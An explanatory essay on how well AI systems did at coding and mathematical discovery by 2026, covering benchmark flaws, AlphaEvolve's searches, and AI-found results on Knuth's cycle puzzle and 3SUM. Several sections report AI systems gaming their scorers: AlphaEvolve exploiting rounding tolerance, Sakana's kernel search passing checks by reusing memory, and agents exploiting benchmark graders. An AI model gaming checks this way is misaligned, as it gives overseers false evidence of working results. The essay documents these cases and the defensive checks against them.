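The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description didn't mention. For one problem in the code-checking tool pylint, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work the description didn't ask for. One description from the mathematics library SymPy concerns a single bug, but the tests check the fixes for three.

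Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. If they were all impossible, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show improvement.

METR's maintainers found less of this when they looked at failed patches for 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. The two results are compatible, because 27 problems is a small sample and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong.

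Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some original fixes from memory. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID. A higher score could therefore mean that a model was better at programming or that it had seen more of the answers. OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

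OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others were so incomplete that an unfinished patch could pass.

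If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The score alone doesn't show whether the models passed those tasks because the tests were too lenient, because they guessed a hidden requirement, or because they remembered the answer.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards should be published only with an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could use the second score to see whether one model's lead depends on doubtful tasks.

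### More code, but not much more finished software

Developers' impressions and benchmark scores can both overstate or understate what models can do. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI, while Sumner at first didn't expect the Bun translation to work. SWE-bench Verified passed patches that maintainers would reject and failed some that were correct. Someone has to measure the results of ordinary work to find out how large these errors are.

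In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from about 700 companies up to March 2026 to compare changes at companies that adopted AI tools early with changes at those that adopted them later or not at all. After a company adopted agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become larger.

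Much of the extra effort seems to have gone into review. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits the METR study in which maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests. The added review work could also explain why developers' impressions are so favourable, since programmers see the extra code immediately, while their colleagues experience part of the delay.

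The companies were not randomly assigned to adopt AI, so the estimates depend on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways. The estimates also cover whole companies, including employees who rarely used the tools, and agents have improved since March.

A more recent test, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), assessed the quality of six models' output on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that lead its AI capabilities index. A model that falls short may still save an employee time, depending on how long the employee spends correcting its output.

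## Searching for faster algorithms with an automatic scorer

Correcting an agent's work takes up people's time. For some problems, a short program can score any proposed answer, which saves most of that time. A language model can then make thousands of attempts, and people need to look only at the best ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system that works this way.

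### How the search works

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a Gemini model with their scores and asks for a change to the first one.
3. It makes the change and runs the scorer on the new program.
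4. It stores the new program with its score and starts again.

The system mostly picks high-scoring programs as starting points for the model, so useful changes build up. It also keeps some programs that differ from the top-scoring ones, in case the top-scoring ones can't be improved further. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were much worse on both problems they tried.

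The program that evolves often searches for the answer rather than being the answer itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scoring it by the best answer it finds. A single call to the model can therefore lead to millions of attempts that each use little compute.

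Most of the model's changes are useless, but a useless change wastes only one call and one run of the scorer. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. Its tokens cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much, so the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so extra attempts can't always make up for a weaker model.

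### From 49 multiplications to 48

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices ordinarily takes eight multiplications of numbers, and multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with only seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so the method needs seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications.

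The saving grows with the size of the matrices. A program can cut each large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks and use the 48-product method to multiply them, then handle each product of blocks in the same way. If the matrices have n = 4^k rows, k rounds of this take 48^k multiplications. Because k = log₄ n, this equals n^(log₄ 48), or about n^2.7925. Strassen's method takes n^(log₄ 49), or about n^2.8074. The additions don't change these exponents.

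| Rows in each matrix | Ordinary method | Strassen | 48-product method | Saving over Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 49 | 48 | 2% |
| 64 | 262,144 | 117,649 | 110,592 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 68.7 billion | 13.8 billion | 12.2 billion | 12% |

AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by modifying a standard optimisation program that adjusts a table of numbers until the table describes a correct way to multiply matrices. Over 15 successive changes, it added features such as random noise and a penalty for numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers. The scorer rounded every entry to a whole or half number before checking the method, so a method that was only approximately correct couldn't pass. Anyone can check the final method with algebra, without trusting Google or the model.

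### Was the method new?

Novikov and colleagues write that multiplying 4×4 matrices in fewer than 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a website for users of the mathematics program Maple, objects that Winograd published a method in 1968 that takes 48. Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

These older methods work only on ordinary numbers. For example, the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ normally requires two multiplications. Winograd's method calculates (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) and subtracts a₁a₂ and b₂b₁. Each subtracted product involves only one of the two matrices, so the program can calculate it once and reuse it for several entries. The result, a₁b₁ + b₂a₂, is correct only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. This is always true for numbers but usually false for matrices, so the method can't multiply blocks and its saving can't grow in the way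 the table shows. Novikov and colleagues mention this restriction in a footnote, so the objection applies only to a careless reading of their claim.

AlphaEvolve may still not have been first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that someone had announced a similar result earlier.

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Ernest Davis points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true number of multiplications for real matrices could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Within weeks, Dumas and colleagues removed this problem by finding an equivalent method that uses only fractions and whole numbers. They got it by changing coordinates in AlphaEvolve's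 solution, without a new search.

### Was the method useful?

AlphaEvolve's 48-product method set a record for 4×4 matrices but not for matrix multiplication in general, because mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents. The lowest in 2024 was 2.3713, though Davis calls the algorithms behind it completely impractical. Smirnov's method, which is small like AlphaEvolve's, also has a lower exponent. *Matrix multiplication update*, a mathematician's blog post, describes how it multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 one with 40 multiplications. Applied repeatedly, it gives an exponent of 3 log₅₄ 40, or about 2.774, where 54 is 3 × 3 × 6.

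AlphaEvolve's method is also unlikely to make ordinary programs faster. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counted 1,264 additions in it before any tidying up, compared with 318 in Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues reduced the total operations to about 10.84n^2.7925, while Strassen's original method takes about 7n^2.8074, so the new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about six trillion rows. A further version by Dumas and colleagues lowers the 10.84 to 7. But computers spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of memory, so the ordinary method is usually the fastest in practice.

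Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 48 as still the record and 47 as an open problem.

### The record over whole lists of problems

Researchers have reported AlphaEvolve's results on three whole lists of problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the totals for matrix multiplication, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives those for the study by Georgiev and colleagues.

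| List | Beat the best known result | Matched it | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 sizes of matrix | 14 (26%) | 38 (70%) | 2 (4%) |
| Over 50 mathematical problems, May 2025 | About 20% | About 75% | About 5% |
| 67 mathematical problems, November 2025 | 23 (34%) | 36 (54%) | 8 (12%) |

The last two lists overlap, so their results can't be added together. Davis complained that for the first list of mathematical problems, DeepMind published only the 13 successes and left out the problems on which AlphaEvolve matched the record or fell short of it. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by reporting every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly.

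The 34% is not a success rate for open problems in general. Some of the 67 problems already had proven best answers, which AlphaEvolve could at most match. On the other hand, the researchers mostly chose problems that ask for an object with a high score, the kind the system needs. It did poorly on some problems about prime numbers, even with expert hints, and disproved no major conjecture.

Many of the improvements were also small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could probably have obtained any one of the results in a few months. With AlphaEvolve, people who weren't experts in most of these fields got comparable results in a day or two.

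Contamination could make the record look better than it is. In *math discovery at scale* (2025), Tao, who took part in the study, says the system often guessed the known answer to a famous problem almost at once. The team also thought it had found a clear improvement on a problem about sets of points in four dimensions, but then learned that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction. The model may have seen that paper in training, though it can't have copied the results that improve on everything in print.

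People contributed more than the starting program. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to build the smallest set of points with a certain property. Without hints, it found only fairly large sets. When the researchers told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it immediately did much better and eventually reached that size. The researchers spent up to a few hours on average setting up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores led to valid solutions.

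The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Results from 2026

The most notable result in matrix multiplication since then concerns the exponent. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) builds on the theory behind the 2.3713 figure, which turns the search for a better exponent into a very large optimisation problem. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design a better algorithm for solving that problem, so AlphaEvolve improved one step of a method that people had invented. By October there were at least two other papers on improving the exponent. One is *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), and the title of the other credits "a MacBook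 and a proof assistant".

Quanta Magazine describes a more surprising discovery about permutations, the different orders a deck of cards can be in. Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians wanted pairs of permutations with an especially complicated set of permutations between them. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code that found examples, but the mathematicians recognised what was interesting about them. Ellenberg noticed that the code shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group then worked out that it was building enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of a cube, which nobody had asked for or known were there.

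Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists many practical uses from the system's first year, including quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error and a 20% cut in one Google database's unnecessary writes to disk. It lists no failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases.

### Why a long search finds flaws in the scorer

A search that makes thousands of attempts can find mistakes in the scorer as well as good answers. Suppose one in every 10,000 new programs gets a high score by exploiting a flaw. After 5,000 programs, there is a 39% chance that at least one has done so. If one does, the system keeps picking it because of its score, and its descendants can fill the database.

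Tao describes a geometry task of finding a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The scorer allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the differences between distances were too small for the scorer to detect. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or giving credit only for what the scorer can prove. For a problem about moving a sofa around a corner, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that definitely stayed inside the corridor at every moment, because checking only separate moments would have let the sofa pass through the wall between checks.

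Another weakness of scorers that measure speed is that timings vary by chance. If 1,000 equally fast programs are each timed once, with a typical error of 2%, the one with the best timing will probably look 6% or 7% faster than it is. Timing that program again removes this bias. Even accurate timings cover only the inputs tested, so they can't prove how a program's running time grows across all inputs.

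### Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-up

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a similar evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models.

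Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where the company had claimed a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code. Bizety's *Cool Startup* also credits the tester @main_horse with discovering that the system had got around the correctness checks.

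The flaw involved reused memory. A scorer checks a kernel by comparing its output with that of a trusted program. The kernel's output can be assigned the same piece of memory that the trusted program used, with the trusted program's answer still in it. A kernel that does almost nothing then appears to have produced the right answer in almost no time.

Sakana apologised within days, said it had found other exploits, and changed its scorer to close many of them. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results showed a real improvement of 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. A 100% improvement makes a program twice as fast, which is a fiftieth of the largest speedup Sakana originally claimed.

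In September the company published a stricter test in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that existing kernel benchmarks have loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions, but they still report kernels that run faster than PyTorch. The correction therefore refutes the announced speed-ups, but not the idea that this kind of search can write faster kernels.

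### Checks that would have caught it

The simplest check is to fill the output memory with meaningless values before each run, so that a kernel that writes nothing fails. Sakana averaged its timings over 2,000 runs, which makes them more precise but doesn't show whether the kernel did the work. Testing on fresh inputs wouldn't have exposed the flaw either, if the trusted program ran first each time and left the new answer in memory.

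Someone should also have checked whether the hardware allowed a hundredfold speed-up over code that experts had already optimised. No kernel can finish faster than the processor can read the inputs and write the outputs. The most direct test, which the outsiders used, is to run the kernel in a real program and time the whole job.

Someone should also read the winning code. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) automated this for Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, a program reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct. If the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch's own functions, the program rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

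Google took similar precautions when it used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel for training Gemini. The system could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the calculation, and engineers held back half of the input sizes for a final test. The average speed-up was 23%, which is within Sakana's corrected range. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* now advises AlphaEvolve's customers to check the winning program on held-out data after every search.

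Flawed scorers are common outside this field too. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. Leading models given only the task description could get a passing score on 323 of the tasks (16%) by exploiting the scorer.

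## Two open problems in algorithms: Knuth's cycles and 3SUM

AlphaEvolve can search only after people have turned a problem into a score. Sceptics used to ask why language models hadn't made discoveries without such help, given how much they had read. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel putting this question to a scientist. Patel said that models had memorised almost everything people know but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a possible cure.

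The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer. The next month Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, warned that, without a change in research, AI would produce no new Einstein, only "yes-men on servers", according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025). One forum commenter argued that language models had never had an interesting new idea in any field and probably never would. Another defended them on the grounds that people miss connections too, since millions must have looked at good maps of the world without thinking of continental drift.

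The sceptics were describing what people had seen by early 2025, when models were much weaker and few people had set them to work on a research problem for hours. One confirmed discovery is enough to refute the claim that models can't make any, and two problems in algorithms, both solved in 2026, provide examples. The first is a puzzle by Donald Knuth, and almost every step towards its solution was logged. The second is 3SUM, whose solution overturned a belief on which computer scientists had built a whole field, but Anthropic has published very little about how its model found it.

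### A puzzle on a 3×3×3 grid

Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote the multivolume reference work *The Art of Computer Programming*. In *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026), he explains that the problem came up while he was writing about Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed tours that visit every point of a network exactly once.

Each of the 27 points in a 3×3×3 grid has a label of three digits, i, j and k, which run from 0 to 2. Three one-way arrows leave each point, each raising a different digit by 1, and a 2 goes back to 0. The arrows from 012, for example, lead to 112, 022 and 010. The task is to colour the 81 arrows red, blue and green so that each colour forms a single tour of all 27 points.

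The obvious colouring, in which red always raises i, fails because the red path from 000 goes to 100, then 200, then back to 000. Red makes nine loops of three points each instead of one tour of all 27.

Knuth had a solution for this grid and wanted a rule that works on an m×m×m grid for every m above 2. His friend Filip Stappers found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, which made it likely that solutions always exist but didn't reveal a rule. Knuth had been working on the problem for several weeks when Stappers gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, using Knuth's exact wording.

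### Thirty-one explorations

Stappers told Claude to write up each experiment in a file before starting the next, so Knuth could follow the search afterwards.

Claude first restated the problem as choosing, at each point, one of the six ways to give the three arrows different colours. It tried some simple formulas for the choice, but none worked. It then tried to search through the combinations for the 3×3×3 grid, but there are 6^27, or about 10^21, and the search was too slow.

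Next, Claude looked at a flat grid with two arrows per point. A path that snakes across this grid makes one complete tour, and the unused arrows make another. Claude built a three-dimensional snake and tried to split the unused arrows into two more tours. It pursued this idea in its third, fourth and fifth explorations, but neither this nor several other approaches worked.

The fifteenth exploration produced the most important idea, which was to split the grid into m layers according to s, the remainder when the sum of a point's three digits is divided by m. Every arrow raises one digit by 1, which also raises s by 1, so each arrow leads to the next layer, or from the last layer back to layer 0.

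The layers make a tour much easier to analyse because the tour returns to layer 0 every m steps. If it visits all m² points of that layer before repeating any, it must cover all m³ points of the grid. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, a later note on the same problem, proves this in a few lines.

With the layers in place, a systematic search solved the 3×3×3 grid in a tenth of a second. In exploration 20, Claude also found solutions by simulated annealing (SA), which makes random changes and gradually becomes less likely to keep those that make things worse. Claude then ran SA on a larger scale but found no pattern. After exploration 25 it wrote, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction."

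Claude came close in exploration 27, when it swapped the roles of the digits in its three-dimensional snake to get two more snakes. Each of the three was a complete tour for every m from 3 to 9, but they clashed at a few points (only 24 of the 729 on the 9×9×9 grid). Two explorations later, Claude proved that no solution of this type could work.

It then went back to the solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one digit. Exploration 31 turned this into a general rule, and a program confirmed it for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. About an hour had passed since the start of the session. This is the rule, with Knuth's three cycles as colours:

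| Layer | Points | Red raises | Blue raises | Green raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | All others | k | j | i |
| s from 1 to m − 2 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s from 1 to m − 2 | All others | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | All others | j | k | i |

On the 3×3×3 grid, the red tour can start with the nine points where i = 0, in the order 022, 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020, 021. It then steps to 121 and visits all nine points with i = 1 before those with i = 2.

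### Stappers, Claude and Knuth

Claude had a rule that worked on five grids, but no proof. Stappers tested it for every odd m up to 101, where the grid has more than a million points, and it never failed. Knuth then proved that it works for every odd m.

His proof for the red tour follows the pattern in the example. On the red tour, i increases only in layer 0, and only where j = m − 1, so Knuth had to show that the tour visits all m² points with one value of i before it reaches the next. While i is 0, k goes up by 2 between one visit to layer 0 and the next. Steps of 2 around a circle of five places reach 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, but on a circle of six they go from 0 to 2 to 4 and back to 0, missing half the places, so this part of the proof needs m to be odd. By March 4, Kim Morrison had translated Knuth's proof into Lean, so a computer has checked it too.

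Stappers also had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, which lost some earlier results, and remind it to update its notes after every two or three test programs. All the coaching that Knuth describes in the successful session concerned record-keeping rather than mathematics. The construction was therefore Claude's own, though Claude had the advantage of being able to test each idea itself, because a short program can follow the three tours and count the points.

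To see how special Claude's rule was, Knuth then considered all rules in which the choice depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m − 1 or in between. The 3×3×3 grid has 4,554 solutions, and 760 of them, about one in six, extend to a rule of this kind that works for every odd m.

Anyone who guessed the right form for the rule could therefore have picked solutions for the 3×3×3 grid at random and expected to find a general one after about six tries. Guessing the form was the difficult part, and it took Claude 30 explorations. Maximilian Reitbauer soon found a simpler rule that uses only s and j, and produced a proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth noticed that this rule was number 369 on his own list, so he would have found it if he had gone through the whole list.

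### Grids of even size

Claude didn't solve the problem for even m. Two mathematicians proved in 1982 that m = 2 is impossible. Claude found separate solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 during the original session but no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it got stuck and eventually couldn't write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped it.

Stappers tried again on March 2, for about four hours. Claude wrote a program that built part of a solution and searched for the rest, then spent much of its time making the search faster instead of looking for a rule. This time Stappers gave technical help by suggesting a search tool from Google, which found solutions within seconds.

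Other people settled the question that same week with other models. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-Codex to get a program for even m from 8 upwards and tested it on grids up to m = 2,000, which has eight billion points. GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof, which Ho says he didn't edit. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude agents together, found a considerably simpler rule. Brenner, Lin, Woodruff and Mirrokni later supplied an informal proof of the even case for *LEAP* (2026), a study of AI systems for formal mathematics.

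The even case was beyond one model in one set-up for only a few days, though someone who had seen only Stappers's two sessions might have concluded that it was beyond current models.

A problem's "open" label can also be out of date. Google DeepMind's entry *Claude's Cycles*, in a collection of formally stated conjectures, still listed the even case as open after Knuth had reported the solution.

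### 3SUM and shortest paths

Knuth's problem was a few weeks old and mattered to few people besides him, whereas computer scientists had been trying for decades to improve on the standard algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, the answer is yes, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two pointers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it. With n numbers, each search takes about n steps, so the whole method takes about n² steps.

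All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every pair of places in a network. A textbook method takes each place in turn and checks, for every pair, whether going through it shortens the route. With n places, that takes about n³ steps.

Researchers had made both methods slightly faster, but only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3SUM in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2. The APSP hypothesis is the same claim about APSP for powers below 3.

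Many other results depended on these two guesses. Researchers in fine-grained complexity prove reductions, which show how a faster algorithm for one problem would give a faster algorithm for another. In *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams showed that APSP and a group of other problems either all have algorithms that beat n³ by a fixed power or all lack them. Researchers later added many more problems, such as comparing two tree-shaped structures, which biologists do with RNA. A programmer who couldn't find a faster algorithm for one of these problems could cite the hypothesis as a reason to stop looking.

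The evidence for the hypotheses was weaker than their influence suggests. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft listing the reasons to believe them. The main one was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. For P versus NP, there is another reason to doubt that fast algorithms exist. By a known theorem, a fast algorithm for one hard problem would give fast algorithms for a huge class of others, which seems too good to be true. Gasarch regretted that 3SUM and APSP had no such theorem.

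Experts still took the hypotheses seriously. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues) called the 3SUM hypothesis central to the field. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, a co-author, helped refute the hypothesis eight months later.

### How the new algorithm works

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995, for whole numbers that aren't extremely large. Both results come from one new algorithm for a different problem, which is easier to picture with people and jobs.

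Suppose there are N people, N jobs and D skills. One table lists the skills each person has, and another lists the skills each job needs. For certain pairs of a person and a job, we want to know how many of the needed skills the person has. We are given these pairs, which make up only one in every √D of all possible pairs.

With 10,000 skills, one pair in 100 matters. Checking each of those pairs skill by skill takes 10,000 × N²/100, or 100N², steps. Treating the two tables as matrices and multiplying them with a fast method takes slightly more than N² steps, but it also computes the 99% of answers that aren't needed. Computer scientists suspected that no method could do much better than N² steps, even when only 1% of the answers are needed.

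Fast methods, like Strassen's, repeatedly split a large product into smaller ones until only multiplications of single numbers remain. A multiplication can be skipped if only unwanted answers need it. But each multiplication usually contributes to many answers, so computing the wanted 1% may still require nearly all of them.

The new algorithm applies this idea to Coppersmith's 1982 method, which builds on an identity of Schönhage's that uses ten multiplications. In that method, each answer needs one multiplication of its own and shares all its others with many answers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams count how much the wanted answers overlap and find that together these answers need only about N²/D^(1/18) multiplications. The additions that prepare these multiplications involve one table at a time, so the program can do them once and reuse the results. Ignoring constant factors, a refined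 version takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, or 0.56N² with 10,000 skills.

The last part of the argument came from earlier work, which had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems like the one about people and jobs. Researchers had used these conversions to argue that the matching problem must be hard, since a fast method for it would disprove both hypotheses. Once a fast method existed, the same conversions turned it into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

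### The size of the gain

The conversions lose most of an already small saving. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new algorithm would need about 1.7% fewer steps than the textbook method. To halve the number of steps, the list would have to contain about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Even this comparison is too favorable to the method because it leaves out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The method also needs N to be at least D^18, which is nearly 69 billion people with only four skills.

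So nobody will find routes or search lists faster with this algorithm. It matters because the hypotheses ruled out saving any fixed power of n, however small. Every problem equivalent to 3SUM or APSP now has a faster algorithm too. Problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line, don't get a faster algorithm from this result, but researchers have lost their main reason for thinking that none exists.

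Gasarch suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one, that no algorithm can beat n^1.5, and jokes that it may last only until AI beats that too. By the end of October, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another of the field's basic assumptions, had also been disproved. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity credits OpenAI with an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model found.

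### A result nobody had asked for

According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, the 3SUM result began when someone at Anthropic was using an unreleased model to explore unsolved questions in theoretical cryptography. One question concerned encryption schemes that would be secure if a certain problem about networks were hard enough. The employee asked the model to check and improve the schemes. Instead, it found a faster algorithm for the network problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens of output, with no human input along the way.

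Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified it, replaced one of the model's conversions with known ones, worked out the consequences for dozens of other problems, and wrote an explanation that non-experts can follow. They also extended the algorithm to answer questions that arrive one at a time. After they finished, an internal Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of the main results and all the earlier results they depend on, so there is no real doubt that the hypotheses are false.

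This is close to what Patel asked for. The model connected a matrix method from 1982 with a problem about encryption and got a result that experts had thought impossible. The result also doesn't fit Wolf's description well, since a yes-man would only have checked the encryption schemes and suggested improvements.

### What is known about the attempts

| | Knuth's problem, odd m | 3SUM and APSP |
|---|---|---|
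| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, on general sale | Unreleased research model |
| Request | Knuth's statement of the problem | Check and improve encryption schemes |
| Help during the search | Restarts and reminders | None |
| Length of the search | About an hour | 16 million output tokens |
| Cost | Not published | Not published |
| Record of dead ends | Most of the 31 explorations | Not published |
| Other attempts | Two failures on even m | Not published |

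Each of the 31 explorations built on earlier ones, so together they count as one attempt, not as 30 failures and one success. Stappers had one success on odd m and two failures on even m, which is too few attempts to estimate a success rate. Knuth also probably wouldn't have written his note if the first session had failed. The note is useful because it shows how Claude worked in detail: it dropped bad ideas, went back to an earlier result and found a pattern in it, and needed someone to keep it running.

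Much less is public about the 3SUM search. The employee was investigating several open problems, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many, or how many sessions produced nothing. The model's success rate on such problems might therefore be one in three or one in 3,000. The successful session wasn't huge, though, since the agents that translated Bun generated 43 times as many tokens.

Anthropic has disclosed more about another result, a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. It reports that the work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, and that the model began by generating and trying 650 ideas. Sumner, who ran the Bun translation and is not a mathematician, wrote the prompt. These figures, too, cover only a problem on which the model succeeded.

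### How close people were

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried the approach of skipping unneeded multiplications in other matrix methods, without success. They hadn't tried it on the Coppersmith method, where it works.

One of the two later ran a small experiment to see how much had been missing. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, both on general sale, received a doctoral student's unpublished 2023 notes on the approach, Coppersmith's paper, and a paper of related conjectures to refute. In one attempt each, with two prompts, Fable found the key algorithm in about 50 minutes and Opus in a little over 70. Without the student's notes, each model failed at the first step in all three attempts.

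The pattern is unlikely to be luck, even with only eight runs. If the notes had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 28 chance that the two successes would be the two runs with notes. The experiment suggests that choosing the approach was the hard part, and that ordinary models could do the rest.

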